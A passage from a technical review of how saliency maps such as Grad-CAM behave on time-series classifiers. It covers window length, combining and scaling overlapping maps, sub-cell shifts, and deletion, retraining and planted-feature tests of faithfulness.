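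Window length also affects how well the labels fit the data. *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Canham and Western, 2023) studied networks that classify EEG recordings as normal or abnormal. During training, each window inherits the label of its recording, so a short window from an abnormal recording may contain nothing abnormal. A network trained on such windows can learn to treat ordinary brain activity as evidence of abnormality, and a faithful map would then highlight that activity. Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher with 600-second windows than with 60-second windows, although it did not rise at every step in between. The longer windows also left far fewer examples, 4,340 instead of 57,482.

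Accuracy does not always keep rising with window length. *EyeBrain* (2026) classified mental activity from pupil size and eye fixations, and its F1 scores were highest with 90-second windows for two classifiers and 75-second windows for a third.

### Evidence from maps

Few published studies compare Grad-CAM maps across window lengths. The cell counts, event shares and edge effects above follow from arithmetic, and nobody seems to have measured how much they matter in trained signal networks.

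Sasaoka, Hou and colleagues (2023) studied a related question in *Deep Learning for Detecting Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescences*. They trained a one-dimensional network to sort detector data into noise and three kinds of merger: two black holes, a neutron star with a black hole, and two neutron stars. Lighter pairs take longer to spiral together within the detectors' range, so the signals get longer in that order. For two black holes, the Grad-CAM map peaked around the moment of merger. For the mixed pair, it peaked before the merger, and for two neutron stars it peaked earlier still, with several lower peaks. Sasaoka and colleagues conclude that the network relies more on data from before the merger as the signal gets longer.

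Every window lasted 4 seconds, so this result concerns signal duration rather than window length, and it rests on one published example per class. Each map is computed from a different class score, so the peak may have moved partly because the classes have different weights. The network also ends in two fully connected layers, so the Grad-CAM map need not match how the network computes the score. Padding is a less likely explanation. It can distort the map in the last 0.1 seconds of the window, where the mergers lay, but this was true of all three kinds of merger, so padding alone cannot explain the differences between them. The physical explanation is plausible, since a longer approach spreads the evidence over more time. Putting the same neutron-star signal into windows of 2, 4 and 8 seconds would show how window length affects the map.

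A network can locate a short event within a long window. Abdullin and colleagues describe how Majstorović and colleagues (2023) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to an earthquake detector. The detector had learned where in a long window the earthquake lay, although its training data did not include that information.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) varied the window length and scored the explanations. It found signs of a trade-off between having enough context and keeping attributions specific, and settled on a moderate window of 50 time steps. However, its scores measure whether the method identifies the faulty variable, not whether it finds the right moment. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that the number of segments matters more for SHAP than how their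 borders are placed, but these segments are part of the explanation method, and changing them doesn't change the classifier's window.

More often, researchers tune the window for accuracy and then compute maps only for the window they chose. Bose, Maiti and colleagues (2026), in *AI Generalisation Gap in Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging*, classified sleep stages from EEG and chose a window of nine 30-second epochs with a step of four, as the best balance between coverage and efficiency. Clinicians then examined Grad-CAM maps from a network trained on largely healthy sleepers. On stroke patients, the maps often highlighted parts of the EEG irrelevant to sleep stages. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the difference between healthy and diseased sleep, which is reasonable given how sharply accuracy fell. But with maps from only one window length, we cannot tell whether another length would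 have moved some of those highlights.

### Joining overlapping maps

When windows overlap, each moment of the recording has several map values. The usual way to combine them is to place every map at its window's position in the recording and average the values at each moment:

$$\bar R(t) = \frac{1}{N(t)} \sum_{w} R_w(t - \tau_w) ,$$

where $\tau_w$ is the start of window $w$, and the sum runs over the $N(t)$ windows that cover time $t$. With 10-second windows and a 2-second hop, five windows cover each moment, apart from the beginning and end of the recording.

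This average can make a highlight wider but better centred. In the five-layer network, a 2-second hop is 500 samples, which is not a multiple of the 32-sample cell spacing, so the cells of the five windows fall at slightly different times. Suppose an event activates only the nearest cell in each window and lies 10 samples after a cell of the first window. The event then appears 10 samples early, 10 late, 2 early, 14 early and 6 late in the five maps. On average, it appears 2 samples (8 ms) early, whereas a single map could be off by 16 samples (64 ms). The combined highlight is 352 ms wide at its base, compared with 256 ms for one map.

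A hop of 480 samples is exactly 15 cell spacings, so all the cells would line up. Every map, and therefore their average, would place the event 10 samples early. The maps would agree better with each other without being more accurate. Neither choice of hop shortens the receptive field or corrects a filter that always responds to one side of the event.

Averaging the windows' predictions blurs far more than averaging their maps. *PAMI* (2023) averages predictions to explain image classifiers, giving each pixel the mean class probability of all the image parts that cover it. The paper notes that the size of the parts affects the resolution of the result. For a recording, suppose a classifier outputs 1 for every window that contains an event and 0 for the others. If the hop is short, the average at a distance $d$ from the event is $1 - d/L$, where $L$ is the window length. This is a triangle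 twice as wide as the window, so longer windows give coarser maps. With 10-second windows, the triangle is 20 seconds wide, whatever the network's strides.

The average can be weighted. *Needles in Needle Stacks* (2024) combines the predicted probabilities of overlapping windows on clinical waveforms using Gaussian weights, which are larger for windows centred near the given moment. The same weights would suit saliency maps because they would reduce the influence of cells near the padded edges.

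### Scaling each window separately

Dividing each window's map by its own maximum removes the difference between a window with strong evidence and one with none. In the earlier example, a window with the event has a peak of 5 and a background of 0.1, while an empty window has 0.1 everywhere. After scaling, the background is 0.02 in the first window and 1 in the second, so the empty window looks as important as the event.

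With 10-second windows and a short hop, the average of the scaled maps is 1 at the event, about 0.02 right beside it, 0.51 five seconds away, and 1 again from ten seconds onwards. Empty signal far from the event therefore scores as high as the event itself. Averaging first and scaling afterwards gives 1 at the event and 0.02 everywhere else.

*Using Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery in Physiological Signals* (2020) aligns CAM maps around a landmark such as the main spike of the heartbeat, scales each map to between 0 and 1, and then averages them over the test set. A signal with hardly any evidence for the class therefore affects the mean map as much as one with a lot.

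*SESS* (2022) also scales the map of each image patch separately, but first discards patches with low class scores. On a recording, this filter would remove most of the empty windows. However, it needs a threshold, and the windows that pass still count equally.

A more direct solution is to use one scale for all windows. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) recommends this for sets of images, with the scale set by the 99th percentile of all values rather than the maximum, so that a few outliers don't determine it. If a recording has one artefact at 50, dividing by the maximum would reduce the event at 5 to 0.1. In *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024), maps on a common scale faded as the classifier became less confident, but separately scaled maps did not.

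Under average pooling, Grad-CAM's weights contain a factor of one over the number of cells, so maps from windows of different lengths can share a scale only after each is multiplied by its number of cells.

The choice of formula matters as well. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes two: set negative values to zero and divide by the maximum, or subtract the minimum and divide by the range. The second always produces a peak, even in a window where every cell counted against the class. Programs also tend to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the peak becomes

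$$\frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \varepsilon} .$$

As *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out, the map stays below half brightness whenever its range is smaller than $\varepsilon$. An empty window can therefore look dark in one program and bright in another. A given $\varepsilon$ dims longer windows more, because average pooling makes their raw values smaller. With a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the event in the earlier example would peak at 0.97 in the 2-second window and 0.68 in the 30-second one.

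Sasaoka and colleagues avoided the problem by plotting all their maps on the same axis, from 0 to 2. The map for pure noise is almost flat, and they interpret this to mean that no part of the input was important to the network's output. If they had scaled each map to its own range, small fluctuations in the noise map would have looked like detections.

Scaling the input can have a similar effect before the network runs. Abdullin and colleagues describe amplitude normalisation as standard in microseismic detection. If a program divides each window by that window's largest value, a beat of height 1 enters the network as 1 in a clean window but as 0.1 in a window that also contains an artefact of height 10. A longer window is more likely to include such an artefact.

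### Shifts smaller than a cell

Moving the start of a window by a few samples can change the values in a map as well as their positions. For example, suppose a signal is zero except for two neighbouring samples of height 4, and a pooling layer averages samples in pairs. If both samples fall in the same pair, one cell has the value 4. If the window starts one sample later, they fall in different pairs, and two cells have the value 2. A later filter that responds only to values above 3 would detect the event in the first window and miss it in the second.

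Kechris and colleagues show that pooled activations simply move along with the signal if the hop is a multiple of the pooling length, and that this has to hold at every pooling layer. Otherwise the values can change. For a signal with amplitude $A$, no frequencies above $f_{\max}$, and $f_s$ samples per second, they bound the change after pooling over $q$ samples by

$$(q-1)\cdot 2\pi A\,\frac{f_{\max}}{f_s} .$$

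At 250 samples per second with pooling in pairs, a signal with no frequencies above 5 Hz can change by at most 13% of its amplitude. With frequencies up to 40 Hz, the limit is about 100%. These are worst cases, and average errors in simulations were smaller. The limit is higher in deeper layers because earlier pooling leaves fewer samples per second.

When the heart-rate network reused activations from the previous window, its mean error was 4.42 beats per minute with a hop that fitted the pooling and 6.73 with one that did not.

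Image researchers met this problem earlier. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) reduced it by smoothing feature maps before each downsampling step. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that smoothing only partly solves it, because a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the predicted class for images unlike the training data. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) therefore redesigned the non-linear layers too. A signal network with large strides may need similar changes before its maps are stable under small shifts.

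### Sliding the window as a test

A simple check requires only the trained network and a recording with an event at a known time. The first windows start a few samples apart, with starts that span at least one cell spacing. Later windows advance in larger steps until the event has moved from one side of the window to the other. All the raw maps are plotted against recording time on the same scale, and each window's class score is noted.

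The highlight should stay within about half a cell spacing of the event. If it moves in jumps of 128 ms, the cells cause the jumps. If it stays in the same place in the window while the event moves, the cause is probably padding or a position-dependent part of the network.

Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that only copied the height of the signal would follow every event perfectly. A map from the earlier network whose filter always placed the colour 192 ms before the QRS complex would do the same.

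With a flattened head, Grad-CAM can pass the test because it wrongly averages the weights across positions. In the earlier example, the four cells had weights of 1, 0, 0 and −0.6, so a lone activation of 4 adds 4 to the class score at the first cell and subtracts 2.4 at the last. Grad-CAM gives the event 0.4 in both places, so the highlight follows it across the window while the class score falls. HiResCAM's value correctly changes from 4 to −2.4. This is why the test includes the class score. If the score swings while the highlight keeps the same value, the map is missing something that the network uses.

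Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, turned the idea into a number. Let $S_g$ shift a series by $g$ samples, with samples that leave on the right re-entering on the left, and let $e(x)$ be the map for signal $x$ with $n$ samples. Their score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=0}^{n-1} \cos\big(e(S_g x),\; S_g\, e(x)\big) ,$$

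the average cosine similarity between the map of the shifted signal and the shifted map. A perfect score is 1. The circular shift keeps the content of the window the same, so a change in the map can't be due to new signal entering. Its drawback is that the join may cut a heartbeat in half.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested methods that assign importance directly to input samples, using 1,000 ECGs and a network with global pooling whose output did not change when the ECG was shifted. Even with this network, methods that compare the signal with a random baseline scored below 1. They then replaced the pooling with a flattened head and trained on randomly shifted ECGs. Shifts barely changed the predictions, but the maps followed the signal much less closely.

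They also propose averaging explanations over many shifts, but only for models whose output does not depend on the shift. The same condition makes sense for overlapping windows. If the class score differs widely between the windows that cover an event, averaging their maps mixes explanations of different predictions.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested shifts without wrapping the signal around. They placed the same short series at the start, middle or end of a longer input and filled the rest with random noise. They trained networks on all three versions and compared how the maps ranked the points of the series. For a convolutional network, the rank correlations (0 means no relation) ranged from −0.03 to 0.48 across five datasets and three methods (permutation, ablation and integrated gradients),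 and transformers did no better.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement a reader would see, because a ranking of all points counts the order of the unimportant ones too. Grad-CAM was not among the methods, and its smoother maps might well agree more. The LSTM, a recurrent network, had much higher correlations, from 0.48 to 0.95, largely because its maps highlighted the last time steps of the input, wherever the series was.

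## Tests that alter the highlighted samples

To test whether a classifier's output depends on the highlighted samples, researchers replace them with uninformative values and run the classifier again. If the map is right, the output should change a lot. Sliding a window along a recording can show that a highlight follows an event, but not that the output depends on that event.

### Deletion and insertion

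A deletion test ranks the samples, or short segments, from the highest map value to the lowest. It replaces them one after another, leaves the earlier replacements in place, and records the class score after each step. With $s_0$ for the score of the intact signal and $s_i$ for the score after $i$ of $m$ replacements, the area under the resulting curve is

$$A = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{s_{i-1}+s_i}{2} .$$

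A small area means the score fell early. For example, suppose five segments contribute 5, 3, 2, 0 and 0 to a class score of 10, and replacing a segment removes exactly its contribution.

| Segments replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest first | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Random order (average) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Lowest first | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 7.6 |

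The 2.4 means little without the other two rows, because a fragile network gives a small area for any order. Many studies therefore report the gap between the reversed order and the normal one, called the degradation score. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, write it as

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - M_i) ,$$

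where $L_i$ and $M_i$ are the outputs after $i$ replacements in lowest-first and highest-first order. In the example, with scores expressed as fractions of 10, it is 0.52. A value of zero means that the order made no difference, and a negative value means that the map had the order backwards.

Baer and colleagues, like most others, use the probability after softmax for these outputs. This probability may barely change when a replacement removes evidence for the predicted class. With two classes, for example, cutting that class's lead in logits from 8 to 5 lowers its probability only from 0.9997 to 0.993.

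Insertion starts from a fully replaced signal and restores the highest-ranked segments first. In the example, the scores are 0, 5, 8, 10, 10, 10, with an area of 7.6, the same as for lowest-first deletion. The areas match because restoring the top two segments produces the same signal as deleting the bottom three. If both tests use the same replacement and run to the end, insertion adds no information to a deletion test that already includes the lowest-first order.

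An insertion test is a useful addition to a deletion test because a map that does poorly on deletion can do perfectly on insertion. In the earlier example of two nearly identical abnormal beats, the map marks only the first, and deleting it lowers the score from 5.0 to 4.9. The deletion test then removes samples with a map value of zero in arbitrary order, so it may not reach the second beat until much later. Insertion brings the score to 5.0 at the first step.

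### What replaces the samples

A network trained on complete signals has no way to represent missing samples, so every replacement creates an artificial signal. Setting a QRS complex to zero leaves what looks like a pause if the ECG baseline is zero, but creates a trough with two steep edges if the baseline is 2. Random noise adds fast fluctuations. A straight line between the two ends avoids any jump but preserves a slow trend, which may have been the evidence the classifier used. Copying the neighbouring stretch gives a realistic texture but may insert a second heartbeat.

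The choice of replacement has a large effect. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) compared 23 replacements on five public datasets and five kinds of network. It scored each replacement from 0 to 1 on an index, defined below, that is high when at least one saliency method's maps separate important from unimportant samples widely and consistently. The table gives the highest-scoring replacement in six cases, with segments of 2.5% of the signal.

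| Dataset | Network | Best replacement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA (engine sensor) | ResNet | Straight line | 0.45 |
| FordB (the same task with noise) | ResNet | Mean of the segment | 0.53 |
| Fetal ECG | ResNet | Copy of the preceding stretch | 0.81 |
| Fetal ECG | Inception | Zero | 0.72 |
| Fetal ECG | LSTM | Copy of both neighbouring stretches | 0.77 |
| Fetal ECG | Dense layers only | Half signal, half noise | 0.83 |

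The four ECG rows use the same data, but a different replacement performs best in each. Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right replacement depends on both the data and what a network has learned to use. A generative model that fills gaps with realistic signal might therefore be a poor choice for a particular network.

The replacements that did best on average were zero, the mean of the whole signal, and a filter that replaces each sample with its second difference. Smoothing did worst, about as badly as the replacements chosen to be deliberately bad. Smoothing removes noise but keeps the overall shape of the signal, so most of the evidence usually survives.

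### How much to replace at a time

Removing one sample from a smooth signal takes away little information, because its neighbours nearly determine it. Selecting samples individually also alters the signal differently for different maps. An interpolated Grad-CAM map is smooth, so its 20 highest samples usually form one or two blocks, and replacing them leaves one or two gaps. The 20 highest samples of an input-gradient map are often scattered, so setting them to zero cuts narrow notches into the signal, which may disturb the network's early filters far more than a gap would. The gradient map can then score better because its highest samples are scattered, whether or not they mark the region the classifier relies on.

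Altering whole segments shifts the advantage to coarse maps, because the usual procedure ranks segments by their mean map value. Suppose a precise map has a single value of 1 in a decisive segment of 64 samples and zeros elsewhere in that segment. The mean is 0.016, so a segment with 0.02 throughout would be altered first. A blurred map with 0.5 across the decisive segment would correctly put that segment first. The results of Šimić and colleagues fit this pattern. Grad-CAM ranked behind feature ablation, a form of occlusion, when segments were 2.5% of the signal, but ahead of it when they were 10%. The researchers suggest that blurrier maps capture large regions better.

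One remedy is to choose a segment length in advance and use it for every method. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, for a network that recognises disturbances in mains voltage. Their signals have 640 samples, and one cycle of the 50 Hz voltage lasts 64 samples. Each deletion or insertion step replaces one full cycle, a length they chose to avoid favouring any method's native resolution. A full cycle is a sensible unit because replacing anything shorter leaves part of a repeating pattern behind.

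The same rule applies to every method, but it may favour Chen and colleagues' own. They build their maps by occluding 64 samples at a time, and the test removes signal in the same portions. They also report the rank correlation between a segment's map value and the drop in probability when they occlude that segment alone. An occlusion map consists of these drops, averaged over overlapping positions, so it should correlate well almost by construction. They compare their maps with ordinary occlusion, LIME and SHAP, but not with Grad-CAM. A fairer design would repeat the test with several segment lengths, such as a quarter of a cycle, one cycle and two cycles, and check whether the ranking of methods holds.

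### A test that works for one class only

In a voltage signal, a cycle of zeros looks like a brief loss of power. Chen and colleagues' network has a class for sags, which are drops in voltage. Replacing part of a sag with zeros could therefore strengthen the prediction that the test is supposed to weaken.

Baer and colleagues looked for this effect in ResNet and InceptionTime networks on four public datasets. They tested five methods: input gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the signal), GradientSHAP and occlusion. Grad-CAM was not among them. To expose differences between two classes, they subtract a penalty from the mean degradation score:

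$$DS_{\text{adj}} = \overline{DS} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\big| .$$

If both classes have the same number of signals, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class means. They sampled 300 signals per class, so both means can be calculated from their tables. On FordA, with InceptionTime, occlusion maps and zero as the replacement, the mean score was 0.205 and the adjusted score −0.001. One class must therefore have averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero. The test supported the maps for only one class, which the mean score alone doesn't show.

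The average also depends on the proportion of signals in each class. The same network and maps would score about 0.37 if 90% of the signals came from the responsive class, but 0.04 if 10% did.

Baer and colleagues think the networks have learned to associate certain values with certain classes, so a replacement can resemble one class and reinforce it. In support of this, the result changed with the constant they inserted. On FordB, moderately positive values around 0.5 worked best, although every signal has a mean of zero. They add that the effect may explain an earlier benchmark of 16 replacements in which, for most datasets, none of the replacements changed the class of more than 60% of the signals.

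The explanation may be simpler for classes that mean "nothing is wrong". Deleting part of a healthy engine's signal cannot create the pattern of a fault, so the network keeps predicting "healthy" even if the map is perfect. On FordA, Šimić and colleagues also found that their index was higher for signals with a symptom than for those without, which they attribute to ResNet needing fewer time points to recognise a symptom. The most suitable replacement also differed between the classes.

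In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) made synthetic signals with the class-defining pattern at a known location. The two classes had the same pattern at different heights or lengths. Maps located the pattern better in the class with the taller or longer version in seven of eight datasets, but the degradation score was better for the other class in six of eight. Within each class and dataset, the correlation between the two measures lay between −0.18 and 0.29, so a map with a good degradation score was hardly more likely to locate the pattern well.

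In an extreme case, a ResNet distinguished a weak sine wave from a strong one. With zero as the replacement value, integrated gradients had a degradation score of 0.78 for the weak wave and −0.07 for the strong one, even though the maps located the strong wave somewhat better. The deletion test was not necessarily wrong, because a network may need only part of a pattern, such as the edges of a step. But a deletion score can't be used to measure whether a map highlights the correct location. The follow-up tested input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, and again left out Grad-CAM.

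### The objection that the altered signal is unfamiliar

A score can also fall because the altered signal is unlike the training data, and the deletion curve looks the same whatever the cause. Šimić and colleagues show a signal whose class probability fell from 1 to 0 within two replacements, regardless of which samples they replaced, so the highest-first curve alone would have looked like an excellent result.

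The reversed order reveals this failure because both curves collapse together, leaving almost no gap between them. When Šimić and colleagues replaced samples with values 100 times larger than anything in the signal, their index for a trained ResNet on FordA was 0.0000.

But the comparison only removes damage that is equal in both orders, and the damage is often unequal. For example, suppose an ECG rests at zero and a "map" merely copies the absolute height of each sample. Replacing the lowest-ranked samples with zero changes almost nothing, because they were already near zero. Replacing the highest-ranked ones removes every QRS complex and makes the signal very unusual. The degradation score will probably be high, although the map contains no information about the network. Any deletion test with zeros should therefore compare a method with this height map as well as the random one, because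 failing to beat the height map leaves little evidence that the method reflects the network.

To answer the objection, some researchers retrain the network, some prepare it in advance for altered signals, and others average results over many classifiers or replacement values.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is the most direct way to keep unfamiliar gaps from lowering a network's accuracy. Researchers remove the highest-ranked samples from every signal in the training and test sets, train a new network on the altered signals, and measure its accuracy. If accuracy still falls, the removed samples must have held information about the class. The procedure works with any map, including Grad-CAM, but it needs a new network for every method and every amount removed, so testing twelve methods at five levels would take 60 training runs.

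Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that the retrained network might not use the same features as the original. Suppose a network recognises infarction only by the calibration pulse from the earlier example, and a faithful map marks the pulse. After ROAR removes the pulse, the new network can learn to use the ST segment instead and may be just as accurate, so the faithful map would fail the test. ROAR thus measures how much accurate classification depends on the removed samples, not whether the original network used them. The same limitation affected Omae and colleagues when they retrained after dropping sensors.

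The position of the gaps can also reveal the class. If the maps mark the ST segment in infarctions and the P wave in normal beats, the new network can classify beats by where the gap is. Accuracy then stays high even though all the original evidence is gone.

### Training with corrupted samples

To prepare the network for the deletion test, Turbé and colleagues replace parts of the training signals with noise. They replace a random share of each signal, from 0 to 80%, with random values from a normal distribution, in blocks of one to seven time steps. They then compute the maps for this same network and run the deletion test on it with the same kind of noise.

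They measure the drop as a share of the original probability, $\tilde S = (S - S')/S$, where $S$ and $S'$ are the probabilities before and after replacement. Only samples with a positive map value take part. The area under the curve of this drop, $A_{\text{top}}$, should be large when the highest-ranked samples go first. The corresponding area for the lowest-ranked samples, $A_{\text{bottom}}$, should be small. They combine the two as

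$$F = \frac{A_{\text{top}}\,(1-A_{\text{bottom}})}{A_{\text{top}} + (1-A_{\text{bottom}})} .$$

They describe this as a harmonic mean, but the formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so a perfect map scores 0.5 instead of 1. The best value they report is 0.303, which would be 0.606 with that factor included.

The study tested six methods (DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT-SHAP, GradientSHAP, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling), but not Grad-CAM. It used a convolutional, a recurrent and a transformer network on FordA, ECGs and a synthetic dataset. Shapley value sampling had the best or joint-best $A_{\text{top}}$ in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. The exception was the convolutional network on ECGs, where DeepLIFT-SHAP scored 0.465, Shapley value sampling 0.341, a random order 0.047 and KernelSHAP 0.025. KernelSHAP was worse than random in four of the nine combinations.

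Turbé and colleagues also tested whether a sample's map value is proportional to its effect. If it is, replacing samples that hold 30% of the positive total should cause 30% of the drop seen when all positive samples are replaced. No method showed this proportionality. The maps worked only as rankings, so a sample with a value of 0.1 tends to matter more than one with 0.05, but the values can't be used to tell how much more.

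Their conclusion that a drop in their test can no longer come from a shift in the data is too strong. In training, the noise falls at random places, whereas in the test it falls on the samples the map highlights. Suppose a map marks 35 consecutive samples, the length of five blocks. If each block in a training signal had an independent 20% chance of being noise, those five would all be noise in only about 0.03% of signals. The network has therefore been trained on plenty of scattered noise but on very few signals where a whole QRS complex is missing and the rest of the beat is intact. Using longer noise blocks in training would reduce this difference.

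The method also cannot test a network already trained in the ordinary way, as Šimić and colleagues point out. Training a second network with noise brings back part of ROAR's problem. Training with the loss of up to 80% of the input encourages a network to rely on more of the signal, so its maps may be broader than those of the network in use.

### A committee of referee classifiers

*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) keeps the altered signals but reduces the influence of any one classifier's response to them. Its framework, AMEE, selects the classifiers it uses to evaluate explanations from five candidates: a nearest-neighbour method, ROCKET (which applies thousands of random filters), ResNet, and two methods that look for recurring short patterns. AMEE includes a candidate if it beats chance and is at least as accurate as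 the average candidate, or at least 90% accurate when the average is higher than that.

AMEE replaces the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time steps, and records each referee's accuracy on the test set. It uses four kinds of replacement: the mean of the whole dataset, random values around that mean, and the same two calculated separately for each time step. On ECGs aligned by their beats, the mean for each time step is the average heartbeat, so using it would replace a removed QRS complex with an average one, which is far less strange than a gap.

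For every pair of referee and replacement, AMEE then scales the areas under the accuracy curves of all competing maps to between 0 and 1. It averages the scaled areas over the pairs, rescales the averages and reverses them, so that the best map has an "explanation power" of 1 and the worst has 0.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a map of the known true location on a difficult synthetic dataset. It ranked sixth when they used only one of the two replacements based on single time steps, and first when they used all four replacements. Using a single referee classifier could also give misleading rankings. On recordings of people jumping, a random map ranked above all the real ones when the only referee was a ResNet with 92% accuracy. With the full committee of referees, the random map scored 0.24 and the best three maps scored between 0.90 and 1.

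The ResNet result probably comes from replacing samples individually rather than in blocks. A random map scatters the replacements over the whole signal, which can disrupt a convolutional network more than losing one informative block. Adding classifiers that respond differently to the evaluation reduces the effect of this error on the overall result but doesn't correct it.

AMEE has a more basic limitation as a test of faithfulness, because most referees are not the model that the map explains. In the calibration pulse example, a map that correctly marked the pulse would score badly if the referees relied on the ST segment. AMEE is better suited to the aim Nguyen and colleagues describe, finding the most informative explanation for a dataset, than to checking one particular network. Its scaling also hides how much the maps differ, because the best map always gets 1 and the worst 0, even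 if replacing their highlighted samples changed accuracy by nearly the same amount. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight explainers, including integrated gradients and versions of LIME and SHAP, but not Grad-CAM.

### The Consistency-Magnitude-Index

Šimić and colleagues leave the network unchanged, try many ways of replacing samples, and give more weight to those that separate important from unimportant samples. They compare 12 methods, including a random map, on five trained copies of each kind of network, but test Grad-CAM only on the ResNet and Inception networks. Each test run divides the signal into segments of 2.5% or 10% of its length and replaces half of them, starting with either the most or the least important, so the two orders together cover every segment.

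Their index combines size and consistency. For size, they weight the gap between the two curves so that early steps count most:

$$DDS = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i - M_i)\,w_i}{\sum_{i=2}^{n} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \Big(\frac{n-i+1}{n}\Big)^3 ,$$

where $i = 1$ is the intact signal and $n$ is the number of points on the curve. In the example with five segments, this raises the gap from 0.52 to 0.62. With either segment size, the first tenth of the signal to go carries a little over half of the total weight, so the score depends mostly on a map's very highest values.

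For consistency, they take the share of signals with a positive $DDS$ minus the share with a negative one, and call it $PES$. If 90 signals in 100 are positive and 10 negative, $PES$ is 0.8. The Consistency-Magnitude-Index is the harmonic mean of the two sizes:

$$CMI = \frac{2}{|DDS|^{-1} + |PES|^{-1}} ,$$

or zero if $DDS$ (now the mean over all signals) and $PES$ have opposite signs. Values of 0.62 and 0.8 give 0.70. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a tiny gap that happens to be positive for almost every signal does not earn a high score.

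Each replacement produces its own ranking of the methods. The final ranking is an average of these, weighted by the square of the best $CMI$ under each replacement. In one illustration, the best map reaches 0.049 with uniform noise and 0.451 with the mean of the signal, so the ranking from the mean gets about 84 times the weight. Using many replacements adds computing time. With the smaller segments, one map of one signal takes 40 altered copies per replacement, or 920 for all 23.

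The weighting is partly circular because it assumes that a replacement is suitable if some map scores well with it. A replacement that gives high scores to one family of maps receives more weight, which raises that family's rank. Feature ablation, which ranked first overall, works by replacing samples and measuring the change, so the test closely resembles the method. A high index also does not guarantee a realistic signal. On the Wafer dataset, an anomaly detection task, unrealistic values 100 times larger than the signal were among the best replacements on average over the five kinds of network. An anomaly detector may well react to any extreme value, wherever it appears.

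The formula also takes absolute values, so a method whose maps consistently rank the samples backwards gets the same $CMI$ as one whose maps rank them correctly. Šimić and colleagues reason that a user could reverse such a map, but the user would first have to know that it is backwards, which the $CMI$ doesn't show. Anyone who uses the $CMI$ should report the sign of the $DDS$ next to it.

As a check, they computed the index for an untrained ResNet on FordA. No method exceeded 0.006 with any replacement, compared with 0.45 for the trained network. But an untrained network's probabilities may hardly respond to any change in the input, which would make the gap between the curves tiny for every map. A network trained on shuffled labels would be a harder test, because its outputs respond strongly to the signal.

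## Tests with planted features

Deletion tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows where in a real recording the evidence for a class lies. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by creating signals with a class-defining pattern at a known position. They then train a classifier on these signals and measure how much of the saliency map falls on that position.

These tests usually build each signal as the sum of two series, $x = n + f$. The background $n$ is the same kind of noise for every class, and $f$ contains the pattern within one region and is zero elsewhere. The pattern normally starts at a random time, so the network cannot use its position as a shortcut. Since the test does not alter the signals, a score cannot change merely because the input is unlike the training data. But the test measures faithfulness only if the network uses the planted pattern.

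### Two scores

Relevance mass is the share of the map that lies inside the planted region $G$:

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in G} R_t}{\sum_t R_t} .$$

The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on the order of the map values, not their size. The calculation selects samples from the highest map value to the lowest. At each step, precision is the share of selected samples that lie in the region, and recall is the share of the region selected so far.

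Suppose a signal has ten samples and the pattern occupies the fourth and fifth.

| | Map values | Relevance mass | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred map | 0, 0, 1, 4, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Narrow map | 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The blurred map assigns some saliency outside the planted feature but ranks both planted samples at the top. The narrow map puts nearly all its saliency on one planted sample and gives the other a value of zero. The second sample is therefore selected only when all the other zeros are included, which lowers precision to 0.2. As a result, the two scores rank the maps in opposite orders.

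A uniform map would score 0.2 on both measures, because the region covers 20% of the signal. Baer and colleagues correct for this share $p$ by rescaling the area $A$ to $(A-p)/(1-p)$, so that chance gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Negative values can push relevance mass outside the range 0 to 1. If the values inside the region sum to 5 and those outside to −3, the relevance mass is 2.5. Taking absolute values avoids this, but then evidence against the class counts as a success when it falls inside the region.

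### The limit for a coarse map

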